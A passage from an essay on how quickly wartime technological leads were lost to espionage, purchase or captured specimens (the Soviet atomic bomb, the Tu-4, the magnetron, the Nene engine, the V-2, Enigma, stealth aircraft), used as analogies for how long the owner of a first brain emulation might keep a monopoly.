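The implosion material was much bulkier. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of documents came to about 3,000 pages. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018) that Fuchs also revealed that plutonium could react too early, which was new to Soviet physicists because they had no plutonium to measure. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly.

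Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of the spies. Fuchs was a senior theorist who attended meetings across the laboratory's divisions and had earlier helped design the control system of a uranium separation plant. The laboratory gave technicians only the information they needed for their own jobs. Oscar Seborer, an army technician whom historians identified as a spy in 2019, worked in a group that built the bomb's detonating circuit. No evidence shows what he passed on, and Carr thinks it could have covered only a small fraction of the design. These restrictions worked because no single document contained the whole bomb design. They would protect an emulation much less, because a technician who copied the runnable file and the software would have everything needed to run it, without having to understand how it worked.

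According to another oral history at the Nuclear Museum, Britain was Moscow's main source on the Manhattan Project for a couple of years, because Roosevelt and Churchill had partly merged their programmes.

### What the United States gave away

The United States itself revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb could be built, when it destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Until then, governments didn't know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or roughly how much it would cost. Ord compares their position to an auction in which all bidders pay, including those who bid too little to win. A government that knows a bomb is possible can spend heavily without fearing that all the money will be wasted.

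The Soviet Union responded quickly. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, asked Stalin for about 400 more people. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. By 1951 the programme employed over 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

Since 1941, Soviet leaders had had access to Cairncross's summary, which said that a bomb was feasible. But Beria suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to trick the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book on the Soviet programme. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt. Britain's test in 1952 had a similar effect in France. It undermined a feeling there after the war, described in MacKenzie's *Knowing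 Machines*, that only a superpower could build a bomb, and the French government committed itself to a weapon in 1954.

Some American scientists concluded in the late 1940s that the only real secret had been that the bomb worked, so there was little left to protect. In *Why spy?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) contrasts this with the view of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that secrecy could make a rival spend more time and money even if it couldn't keep the bomb from them for ever. Both arguments are sound, but they are about different goals, and Groves's is the relevant one if a monopoly only has to last a few years.

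An emulation project would reveal the same fact by selling emulated work or by letting someone talk to its first emulation. Hanson expected news of a success to bring enormous investment into the race, and the Soviet experience supports him. The owner could avoid this only by keeping the emulation secret, and then could not openly earn money from it.

The United States also published an account of how it had made the bomb. Groves expected many scientists to leave after the war and talk, so he commissioned a public report to set out what they could discuss and what they could be prosecuted for revealing. Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote the *Smyth Report* (1945), which the army released on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion. Princeton University Press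 then printed 60,000 copies, which sold out on the day of publication, and translations followed in Russian and several other languages, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*.

Ord thinks the report would have greatly helped most countries but gave the Soviet Union little new information. It mainly confirmed what the spies had said, some of which Soviet scientists hadn't trusted. One exception was a sentence in the first release about reactor poisoning, in which some products of the chain reaction absorb neutrons and can stop the reactor. Officials had meant to keep this secret and removed the sentence from the second release. Within months, Soviet readers had compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

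The report also helped rivals choose a method. The Americans hadn't known whether uranium-235 or plutonium would work, so they had pursued both at once, and the uranium route cost about three times as much. MacKenzie says that Soviet planners, knowing that both had succeeded, could safely concentrate on plutonium first. According to Holloway, the Soviets still pursued every path, so the report may have increased their confidence more than it saved them money. A rival emulation project would similarly benefit from learning which scanning method and level of biological detail had worked, even if nobody published the software.

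### How much time the spying saved

Ord reports that historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. The two-year figure comes from Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on when Soviet scientists learned about plutonium. Spies reported it in March 1943. Without them, the scientists would have learned about it in August 1945, when the Smyth Report was published.

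If the Soviet test had come one to two years later, the American monopoly would have lasted 61 to 73 months instead of 49, so theft shortened it by about 20 to 33 per cent. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence by 1951 or 1952. If that means the middle of either year, the spies saved about two or three years and shortened the monopoly by 31 to 41 per cent.

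Rhodes's reasoning is open to an objection, because the Soviet programme did little in the 29 months between March 1943 and August 1945. It had about 20 scientists in 1943, and Holloway estimates that the whole effort involved 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. Learning about plutonium 29 months early let a small laboratory work on the right problems, but it didn't mean the plants were built 29 months sooner, because Stalin didn't order a crash programme until after Hiroshima.

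Holloway's own account suggests that uranium and reactors determined how fast the Soviet project moved. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium, and only in 1946 did it find large deposits in its zone of Germany. Khariton had already found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov said that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That uranium alone may have saved as much time as all the spying did, by the lower estimate. Later, technical problems shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year.

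If the Soviet Union had no plutonium for a bomb before 1949, a drawing of the bomb in 1945 could bring the test forward only if Soviet designers would otherwise have needed more than four years. The Americans had needed less than three. The implosion documents may therefore have saved effort and reduced the risk of a failed test, but saved little time. Wellerstein thinks it is quite difficult to say how much time the spies saved, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves and because making the plutonium or uranium is most of the job.

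Soviet scientists repeated the American work partly because they couldn't trust the stolen information. Only a few people knew about the stolen documents, and Kurchatov had to pass off what he had read as his own scientific intuition. According to Khariton, his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. Somebody who stole a runnable emulation and its software could check them with far less work, by starting the emulation and talking to it.

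Holloway knew about the uranium shortage and the reactor problems, and he still estimated that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage. One to two years is therefore a reasonable range for the time espionage saved, but it is historians' judgement, and nobody has derived it from a detailed reconstruction of the Soviet schedule. A saving of six months or three years would not be very surprising. The range also covers only the time saved beyond what the Soviets gained from Hiroshima and the Smyth Report. If the United States had kept the bomb and its methods secret, spies would have been Moscow's only source for the plutonium route, and their reports would have been much more valuable, provided that Beria believed them.

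### Why documents were not enough

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of a working bomb in 1945 but still took almost four years to build a copy. Mackenzie and Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, think this was partly because much of the skill of bomb-making is tacit, meaning that it has not been written down and perhaps cannot be.

Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives the example of Iran's centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. The machines kept destroying themselves, and the engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling them with bare hands. Sweat on a part was enough to unbalance it, so the technicians needed fabric gloves. The plans Iran had obtained apparently didn't mention the gloves.

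Mackenzie and Spinardi make their argument at greatest length in a 1995 journal article, reprinted as a chapter in *Knowing Machines*. The Soviet physicists understood Fuchs's description, but they had little experience of manufacturing. They had to learn to cast large blocks of explosive without flaws and fire all the detonators at the same moment. When Khariton listed 70 people he wanted for the design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. In 1948 the laboratory brought in General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, to take over the engineering.

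Britain should have found the job easier, because more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. But they had agreed to leave their written records behind, and an American law ended the collaboration in 1946. When Britain started its own bomb project in 1947, it also decided to copy the Nagasaki design, and the former Los Alamos scientists wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs was particularly helpful because his work for Moscow had given him an outstanding memory of what the laboratory had done, and unlike his colleagues he had taken some papers with him.

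The British scientists could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked, but they had seen only some of the parts being made. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. They never found a way to stop the explosive lenses from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 they had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of whom worked only on weapons. They tested their bomb in October 1952, after five years of work, longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

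Britain's delay is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it first appears. The historian Michael Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Britain and the Soviet Union both relied on Fuchs, but Britain had him in person while the Soviet Union had only his documents. If personal experience were the main constraint, Britain should have finished faster. MacKenzie attributes the delay partly to other government bodies, which were slow to release skilled staff, and partly to a shortage of resources for making plutonium. Britain also changed the design twice because its engineers thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled bomb. Money and political priority seem to have mattered more than experience.

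Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves raise several other objections. Almost every country had to produce its own plutonium or uranium while it designed its bomb, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. They therefore reject claims that designing a bomb takes a particular number of months. The missing knowledge may also have been metallurgy and engineering that could be written down but that physicists didn't happen to know. The Iranian gloves are an example, since one line in a manual would have solved the problem.

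The record of first tests also counts against a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis about tacit knowledge. MacKenzie notes that the other countries that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s all seem to have succeeded on their first try, which is surprising if the necessary skills are so hard to acquire outside the original laboratory. Dennis mentions Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, whose first two tests failed in 1953 although its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written. But Livermore was deliberately trying a new material, so its failures are weak evidence about copying. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that tacit knowledge seems to matter less for hydrogen bombs, since most countries that followed the United States went from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than it had.

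Buyers can now get much of the equipment that early bomb-makers had to invent, and some of the skill comes with it. Iraq bought furnaces for casting uranium, a press for making explosive lenses and computer programs for weapons work. By 1991, after well over a decade, it still had no settled design, and inspectors blamed a shortage of skilled people. An Israeli air raid had also destroyed the reactor that Iraq may have intended to use for plutonium, so a lack of skill wasn't its only problem.

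Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but makes it fail more often, cost more and take longer. This modest claim holds up well against the objections. It would apply to a rival emulation project that had stolen instructions for preparing and scanning brain tissue, because its technicians would still ruin some brains while learning to follow the instructions.

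Running a stolen emulation would take little of that skill. If the emulated person were one of the owner's scanning specialists, the thief would also have a copy of someone with the skill, though the copy might not be willing to teach it.

### What the United States expected, and what it could do

American intelligence greatly overestimated how long the monopoly would last. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which was responsible for the government's best judgement on the question.

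| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951, "almost certain" | Doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last of these reports appeared five days before the Soviet test. In July 1948 the analysts thought the monopoly would probably last another five years, but it lasted only 14 months. The earliest date they considered possible for a Soviet bomb was still almost a year too late. British intelligence forecast January 1951, which was somewhat closer than the analysts' probable date.

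The analysts correctly thought that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet Union back, but they relied on prewar geological surveys and badly underestimated how much ore it could find. They had evidence of the mistake in early 1947, when a source in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts decided that known Soviet reserves couldn't support such a programme, and kept their forecast.

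American analysts based their estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb on the pace of the American programme. Steury says that they didn't allow for the Smyth Report, espionage, German scientists working in the Soviet Union, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. Soviet planners were too optimistic. The 1949 test came earlier than Washington expected, but about two years after Kurchatov's first target of 1947.

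The owner of the first emulation might misjudge its rivals in the same way. It could easily assume that a rival would need as long for scanning and modelling as it had needed itself, and an undetected theft would make that assumption badly wrong.

The United States could do little with its monopoly. According to Carnegie Quarterly, it had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, far too few to threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union. American officials hoped that the bomb would help them in negotiations over Europe but never worked out a clear strategy for using it. Espionage weakened the monopoly even before it ended, because Stalin knew from Fuchs how few bombs there were. He expected threats, and took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that they wouldn't work.

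The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence against Shulman's view that a lead of a year or so could be decisive. The American stock of bombs grew about sixfold between 1946 and 1948, but that wasn't enough to make the lead decisive. Shulman would answer, fairly, that emulations, unlike bombs, could speed up their own improvement. But an owner whose first emulation filled a computing cluster would start with a similarly small stock of emulations.

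### How quickly the ideas leaked

Ord argues from this case that if a group working on a new technology raised its security to the level of Los Alamos, its key ideas would still reach rivals roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He was writing about AI, and thought that competing teams would then be only just behind the leader.

Ord's own dates mostly fit his range. British scientists finished the MAUD report in July 1941, and the Soviet Union had a summary in September. Fuchs's detailed account of the bomb arrived three months after the first test. News of plutonium took longer. In May 1940, American scientists worked out on paper that plutonium should make a bomb, almost three years before Soviet agents reported it. They isolated it in early 1941, about two years before the Soviet report. A secret that only a few theorists know may therefore last longer than Ord's range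 suggests.

A rival that obtains leaked information may still be years behind. The Soviet Union received its most detailed design information within months but was still four years behind, because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Ord's conclusion is stronger for a technology in which most of the work is developing the ideas, as it would be for emulation if neuron models were the last part to be developed.

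Ord also warns that only the Soviet Union had this kind of success, so the speed of the leaks may reflect advantages that nobody will have again. The Soviet Union had invested heavily in spy networks before the war, communist groups at universities gave it a supply of recruits, and it was an ally of the United States and Britain. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better and offers of payment disgusted some spies. Still, Ord guesses that spying will remain highly effective, and he suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate people as communism once did. It's hard to be more confident than that on the basis of one country's success. But the people guarding the secret did badly even by ordinary standards. Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail at Los Alamos, and Wellerstein notes that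 they didn't catch a single spy there.

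## Wartime technology copied from captured or purchased examples

Soviet designers copied the American atomic bomb from descriptions, because they never had one to take apart. In the same decade, Soviet and German engineers copied a bomber, a radar valve, a jet engine and a rocket from specimens. Most of these copies came only somewhat faster than the bomb, which the Soviet Union tested 46 months after Fuchs's detailed account. If a specimen gave a rival most of what it needs, they should have come much faster.

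| Object and copier | Owner's first use | Rival gets a specimen | First working copy | Copy in service | From specimen to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber, copied by the Soviet Union as the Tu-4 | May 1944 | July 1944 | May 1947 | 1948–49 | 34 months |
| British cavity magnetron, copied by Germany | February 1940 in the laboratory, January 1943 over Germany | February 1943 | March to May 1943 | 1944, in small numbers | 6 to 15 weeks |
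| Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine, copied by the Soviet Union | On sale by 1946 | From December 1946 | Mid-1948 to October 1949 | October 1949 | 18 to 34 months |
| German V-2 rocket, copied by the Soviet Union as the R-1 | 1944 | July 1945 | October 1948 | After the 1948 trials | 39 months |

### The B-29 and the Tu-4

The Soviet Union asked the United States for heavy bombers three times during the war and got none. On 29 July 1944, an American crew returning from a raid in Manchuria had electrical trouble and landed their B-29 at Vladivostok. Two more B-29s followed in November, undamaged but short of fuel, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an account from Canada's national science museums. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and didn't want to provoke it, so it held the crews for some months and kept the aircraft.

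Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, the fullest account of what happened next, relies largely on the recollections of Leonid Kerber, a radio specialist on the project. Test pilots spent weeks relabelling every switch with the help of an English dictionary before they flew one of the bombers in January 1945. Stalin ordered a copy on 22 June 1945, almost eleven months after the first landing, so the copying itself took 23 months. The designer Andrei Tupolev had one B-29 taken apart, kept the second as a reference and left the third flying.

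Engineers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 drawings of them. The work involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the Soviet Union, like the United States, spent more on this bomber than on any earlier aviation project.

Stalin wanted an exact copy because he thought that one change would lead to many others and slow everything down. Tupolev reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and the colour of the interior paint, partly so that the secret police couldn't accuse him of disobedience. But he couldn't copy everything, because Soviet industry couldn't make everything:

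- **Metal sheet.** Much of the B-29's skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres, and Soviet plants worked in metric sizes. Tupolev used sheets of between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres, depending on the place. The finished aircraft weighed only one per cent more than the original.
- **Engines.** The designer Arkadiy Shvetsov supplied an engine of his own, developed from older American designs that the Soviet Union had built under licence. It was slightly more powerful than the B-29's on paper, but early examples overheated.
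- **Electronics.** Gunners on the B-29 aimed their guns by remote control through a system of complex circuits. A Soviet team copied it successfully, to the surprise of Western observers who had thought it beyond them.
- **Tyres.** No Soviet factory could make tyres that large, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus.

The first Tu-4 flew in May 1947. In August the Soviet Union showed three Tu-4s and a passenger version at an air display. The passenger version could fly only because mechanics had fitted it with parts from the dismantled B-29. The bomber became properly operational in 1948 and 1949, after a series of propeller failures, engine fires and landing gear jams. By 1950 the air force had nine regiments of 32 aircraft each.

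It's hard to say how much time the specimens saved. Tupolev had been designing his own long-range bomber since January 1945 and thought copying the B-29 was foolish, but Stalin cancelled his project, so nobody knows when his bomber would have flown. The copy was also less useful than Stalin had hoped. It could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight, and jet aircraft soon made it obsolete.

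Soviet industry learned a great deal from copying the American B-29 bomber as the Tu-4. During the war it had built huge numbers of simple aircraft with largely unskilled labour, and quality had tended to fall as designs became more complicated. The Tu-4 forced hundreds of factories to adopt new materials and manufacturing methods and to meet much stricter standards for parts. Tupolev had a senior official in each ministry made personally responsible for its deliveries, an arrangement Sergei Korolev later used in the space programme. Someone who only ran a stolen emulation would have a working copy far sooner than the Soviets did, but would learn much less about how to make new emulations.

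### The cavity magnetron

Radar finds objects by sending out pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. Waves about ten centimetres long give a sharper picture than longer ones and need smaller aerials, but before 1940 nobody had a practical way to produce them at high power. The cavity magnetron produces them by making electrons circle past hollows in a metal block, which resonate at that wavelength. John Randall and Harry Boot got one working at the University of Birmingham in February 1940. Their device needed vacuum pumps and a large electromagnet. The company GEC turned it into a light, sealed valve that first ran on 29 June, according to IMechE's *Radar and the development of the cavity magnetron*.

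Britain shared this advantage within months. In the autumn of 1940 a mission led by Sir Henry Tizard took a magnetron to the United States, as Brittain (1985) recounts in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*. British officials had hesitated because they feared the design would reach German intelligence. *The development of E1189 magnetron* reports that Bell Laboratories X-rayed the valve and found eight cavities, although the drawings showed six. A spy who had stolen only the drawings would therefore have obtained a different design.

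Sharing the magnetron helped Britain because it brought in American factories. Britain, the United States and Canada together made well over a million magnetrons by the end of the war, according to the Imperial War Museums. An emulation project that lacked computers might similarly share its files with a government or a cloud company to gain access to theirs, and its monopoly would end without any theft.

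The Allies then had to decide whether to use the magnetron where Germany might capture it. British bombers needed it for H2S, a radar that mapped the ground below. In 1942 an American delegation that included the physicist Isidor Rabi warned that flying it over Germany could lose the war. In a recorded interview, *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, the astronomer Bernard Lovell, who worked on H2S, estimates that secrecy delayed the equipment by six months and that using it earlier against submarines would have saved about a million tons of shipping. He admits that this is "just calculation", but even a fraction of that loss would have been a serious harm caused by secrecy.

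H2S made its first raid at the end of January 1943, and within days a bomber carrying it crashed near Rotterdam. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, uses the minutes of the committee that took charge of the wreckage to trace what the Germans did with it. The committee first met on 22 February. By 17 March German engineers were comparing their own power magnetron with a captured British one, from which Bauer infers that they had already made a complete copy. They had certainly delivered four copies by 19 May.

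The design was not entirely new to the Germans. According to Lovell's *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, a German report of February 1943 called the valve a copy of a Russian patent. Lovell later obtained Soviet papers showing that a laboratory in Leningrad had built a working magnetron in the 1930s. Hackenberg, who had collected the wreckage as a young engineer, told Lovell that Hitler had ordered radar engineers to carry on with what they already had. The published idea had been no more use to Germany than the neptunium article was to the Soviet Union before spies explained it. The wreck showed that the device worked and that the enemy thought it worth putting in bombers.

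Germany could make a few magnetrons quickly, but not enough of them. In June 1943 two firms, Sanitas and Telefunken, together produced about five or six copies a week, and by July Sanitas alone was making ten. Around September, bombs destroyed the Sanitas workshop, and Telefunken could manage only five a month. Bauer estimates from serial numbers that Germany made up to 1,000 copies during the war, roughly one for every thousand Allied magnetrons.

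The rest of the radar was just as hard to reproduce as the valve. German engineers had to find or copy sensitive detectors, strong magnets, spark tubes and display screens, often working from smashed examples. Their first complete copy of H2S, built mostly from British modules, had a range of only 6 kilometres in a test flight in July 1943, when it should have had at least 20. Another copy of the same set reached 60 to 70 kilometres in October, and nobody could say exactly why it was so much better.

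Germany's version, called Berlin, took up half the space of H2S. The armed forces had received about 35 by mid-1944. Bauer thinks the factories eventually built about 500, of which perhaps 100 were working when the war ended. By then Germany was short of fuel and had few night fighters left to carry them, so the radar came too late to matter much. The Allies had also moved on to a wavelength of three centimetres, and the Germans were copying that equipment too.

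The wreck helped Germany's defences much sooner. Once engineers knew the wavelength of the bombers' radar, they could build receivers to detect it, which is far easier than building a radar. In October 1943 one of these receivers found the direction of bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away, and Bauer estimates that at least 2,000 sets of this general type were used. A rival may therefore benefit from learning how a technology works long before it can build it.

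Even with the inventors' help, copying a working system wasn't always easy. In *The situation with the Americans and the cavity magnetron*, Lovell recalls that his group sent a British specialist to the United States, who wrote in early 1943 that he had completely failed to get H2S to work there. Lovell blamed a lack of wartime urgency. When bomber crews there later demanded the equipment, American scientists quickly produced an excellent version.

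### The Rolls-Royce Nene

The Soviet Union bought its best early jet engine from Britain. Britain had no monopoly on jets, since a German jet had flown first, in August 1939. But British officials estimated in 1946 that Britain was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

That spring the Soviet government asked to buy Nene and Derwent engines and the right to manufacture them. Britain had large debts and wanted Soviet timber. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the Air Ministry was not worried, because Rolls-Royce was sure it could stay several steps ahead of any customer. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that copies might appear in as little as three to five years.

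The government compromised by selling the engines and keeping the manufacturing rights secret. Hansard (1948), the record of debates in the British parliament, records that the government permitted the sale of 10 Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947. The Soviet Union also bought 30 Derwents. Britain banned further exports in March 1948, after delivering all 55 engines.

Bevin was too optimistic. Smithsonian magazine reports that Soviet engineers had installed exact copies of the Nene in the first MiG-15 fighters 18 months after the first delivery. That date may be slightly early for the copies. The RAF Museum's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis* reports that a prototype flew within eight months, and the first aircraft could well have used purchased engines. Hansard (1953) provides a firmer date. In it, the junior minister Austin Low said that by October 1949 the MiG-15 had reached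 Soviet squadrons and factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity. That was 34 months after deliveries began.

In the same debate the Labour member George Wigg defended the sale. Engineers he had asked told him that the real secret was the "know-how", which nobody could get from an engine. They had good reason to think so. A jet engine has to withstand great heat and stress, and Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, says that the necessary metallurgy and fuel science were beyond the Soviet Union during the war. The Soviet Union built the first jet engine of its own design only in 1945, for ground tests. But Soviet factories mastered the Nene and then improved it. In 1951 the American general Hoyt Vandenberg told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet version was better than any jet engine the United States had.

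Low put the damage at about two years, because the British lead had shrunk from five years in 1946 to three or less in 1949. He was a Conservative attacking a decision by the previous Labour government, so he had a motive to make the loss sound serious. Still, his figure fits his dates. With a five-year lag, the Soviet Union would have had an engine like the Nene in about 1951, and it had one in 1949. Wigg had argued earlier in the debate that, without the sale, Soviet engineers might have developed the German jets they had captured. By 1954 they did have powerful engines of a different type, and seem not to have needed British ones for them. Without the sale, the Soviet Union would probably still have had an engine comparable to the Nene within a few years, but those years included the start of the Korean War, in which American pilots fought the MiG-15.

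Refusing to sell the manufacturing rights at least meant that the Soviet Union had to work out how to make its copies. An emulation owner wouldn't get even that protection from keeping its scanner and methods secret, because a customer that bought the runnable emulation and its software could copy the emulation as often as it liked. The owner would have to sell only the emulation's work and keep the files on its own computers, like the private firm Shulman describes.

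### The V-2 and its engineers

Germany tested the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, in 1942 and fired it at London and other cities from 1944. In July 1945 Soviet forces took over the district where German factories had built it. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II* describes how Soviet engineers set up an institute there and hired dozens of local Germans, few of whom had worked on rockets. The Soviets then secretly recruited experienced people from the western zones.

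The Soviets' most senior recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked at the rocket centre at Peenemünde. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, his staff of hundreds of Germans had to produce a full set of drawings and restart production. By 1946 they were assembling V-2s that could fly. That May, Stalin secretly ordered the whole programme and its German experts to move to the Soviet Union.

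The parts and the people were useful for different things. The Soviet engineer Chertok recalls a quarrel in which a colleague told Korolev that any Soviet aircraft factory could rivet the rocket's body as well as the Germans. But the Soviets didn't know how to make the instruments, or how to control the flight once they had them. In October 1947 the team began launching V-2s at the Kapustin Yar range. The second landed 181 kilometres off target. RussianSpaceWeb reports that Gröttrup sent for two more German engineers, who soon fixed the guidance fault. About half of that autumn's launches succeeded.

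Those rockets still contained German parts. The R-1 was to be the same rocket made from Soviet materials. Zak explains in *R-1 rocket* that Soviet plants had to recreate the processes for making most of its alloys. The first launch, in September 1948, and a second soon after both failed, but the third succeeded on 10 October. Seven of the nine rockets launched that autumn hit the target area.

Historians disagree about how much of this the Soviet Union owed to the Germans. Harrison writes that Soviet authors credited Germany only with showing how to mass-produce missiles, while the American historian Antony Sutton traced nearly all Soviet machinery to the West. Chertok's colleagues may have understood the basics by 1947, as Soviet memoirs maintain, but they still needed two Germans to fix the guidance that October. The Germans had much less influence on later work. Gröttrup's group proposed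 a lighter and better rocket than the R-1, but Korolev lobbied against it, and none of the group's later proposals got past preliminary design.

The R-1 took 39 months with German help, and the Tu-4 took 34 without Boeing engineers. Comparing these times understates how much the Germans helped, because the Soviet Union already had a large aircraft industry and a suitable engine for the Tu-4, but had never built a liquid-fuelled rocket anywhere near the size of the V-2. The German engineers probably saved the most time in the first two years, when they reconstructed the drawings and got complete rockets flying. Nobody has a good estimate of how long the Soviet Union would have taken with the hardware alone.

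Harrison argues more generally that copying requires its own research, and that countries that are good at inventing tend to be good at imitating. All these copiers were capable industrial powers with strong governments. A poorer country that obtained a B-29 would not have been able to copy it.

### Why copying an emulation would be different

These copiers all had to manufacture what they copied. Tupolev learned what he needed by taking a B-29 apart, but he still depended on hundreds of factories to build the copy. German engineers understood the magnetron within weeks but spent the rest of the war trying to produce enough of the devices. Making a single test valve could hold up a production line for a day.

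A runnable emulation is already the finished product. Someone who had it and the emulation software would need only computers, which companies already build for other purposes and which can run a new program without retooling. Every copy would be identical, unlike the German radars. A thief without the software would have a harder job, closer to Tupolev's. A country that couldn't buy enough computers might have to make its own chips, which could take far longer than copying a bomber. But a rival with the emulation, the software and a large enough cluster would have nothing left to manufacture, so the two or three years that most of the copies in this section took would be a poor guide to how long the owner's monopoly would last.

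## Military secrets that outlasted espionage

In the 1940s, Soviet and German engineers needed at most a few years to copy what they had captured or bought. Other military advantages have lasted much longer. Germany never found out during the Second World War that Britain was reading its coded messages. The United States had stealth aircraft for more than thirty years before any rival put one into service, and a single Dutch company, ASML, still makes all the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. These are the best reasons to think an emulation monopoly could last for decades.

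### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine whose rotors scrambled each letter differently. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. From early 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a growing share of the messages. German officers investigated several times why the Allies seemed to know so much, but always decided that Enigma was safe. Most of the public heard about the codebreaking only in 1974, when the former intelligence officer Frederick Winterbotham published his memoir, *The Ultra Secret*.

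Britain kept its codebreaking secret even though nearly 10,000 people worked for Bletchley Park by early 1945. Most of them typed, filed or tended machines and knew little about anyone else's job. Few outsiders were allowed to see the decrypted messages, and commanders needed a cover story before acting on one. In the Mediterranean, Britain would send an aircraft to fly within sight of an enemy convoy before attacking it, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them.

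Germany also had no chance to capture a codebreaking machine in the field, because the machines stayed in Britain and the United States. British bombers, by contrast, carried the magnetron over Germany and lost one within days. An emulation project could follow the codebreakers' example by keeping its emulations in one building, but it would have to give up the income from selling their work.

The codebreakers and commanders knew that Germany could take away their advantage by changing its machines. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park couldn't read their messages for about ten months. An emulation would work just as well after its existence leaked, so the people who knew about it would have less reason to keep it secret.

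Britain was much less successful at keeping the secret from the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, who had earlier given Moscow the summary of the MAUD report, worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943. He passed on decrypted German messages, including some about the coming offensive at Kursk. The Soviet Union was also fighting Germany, so it had good reason to keep the secret too. The owner of an emulation might likewise believe for years that it had the only copy while a rival secretly ran another.

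Cairncross mainly gave the Soviet Union messages that Britain had already decrypted, which didn't enable the Soviets to break Enigma on their own. A stolen emulation would supply the ability to do the work as well as the results.

Keeping a technology secret also doesn't stop other people from inventing it. British engineers built an electronic computer called Colossus to break a different German cipher. It started work at Bletchley Park in early 1944, and Britain kept it secret until the 1970s. But Britain's monopoly on large electronic computers lasted only about two years, because American engineers who knew nothing about Colossus had a more general machine, ENIAC, running by the end of 1945.

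### The American lead in stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft's shape and surface materials reflect very little radar energy back to the receiver. The first comparable aircraft fielded by a rival was China's J-20 fighter, which entered service in 2017 according to Balestrieri (2026), in *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*. The length of the American lead depends on the date from which it is counted.

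| Starting point | Year | Years until 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Have Blue, a secret test aircraft, first flies | 1977 | 40 |
| The F-117 attack aircraft enters service | 1983 | 34 |
| The US Air Force admits that the F-117 exists | 1988 | 29 |
| A Yugoslav missile unit shoots down an F-117 over Serbia | 1999 | 18 |
| The F-22 fighter enters service | 2005 | 12 |

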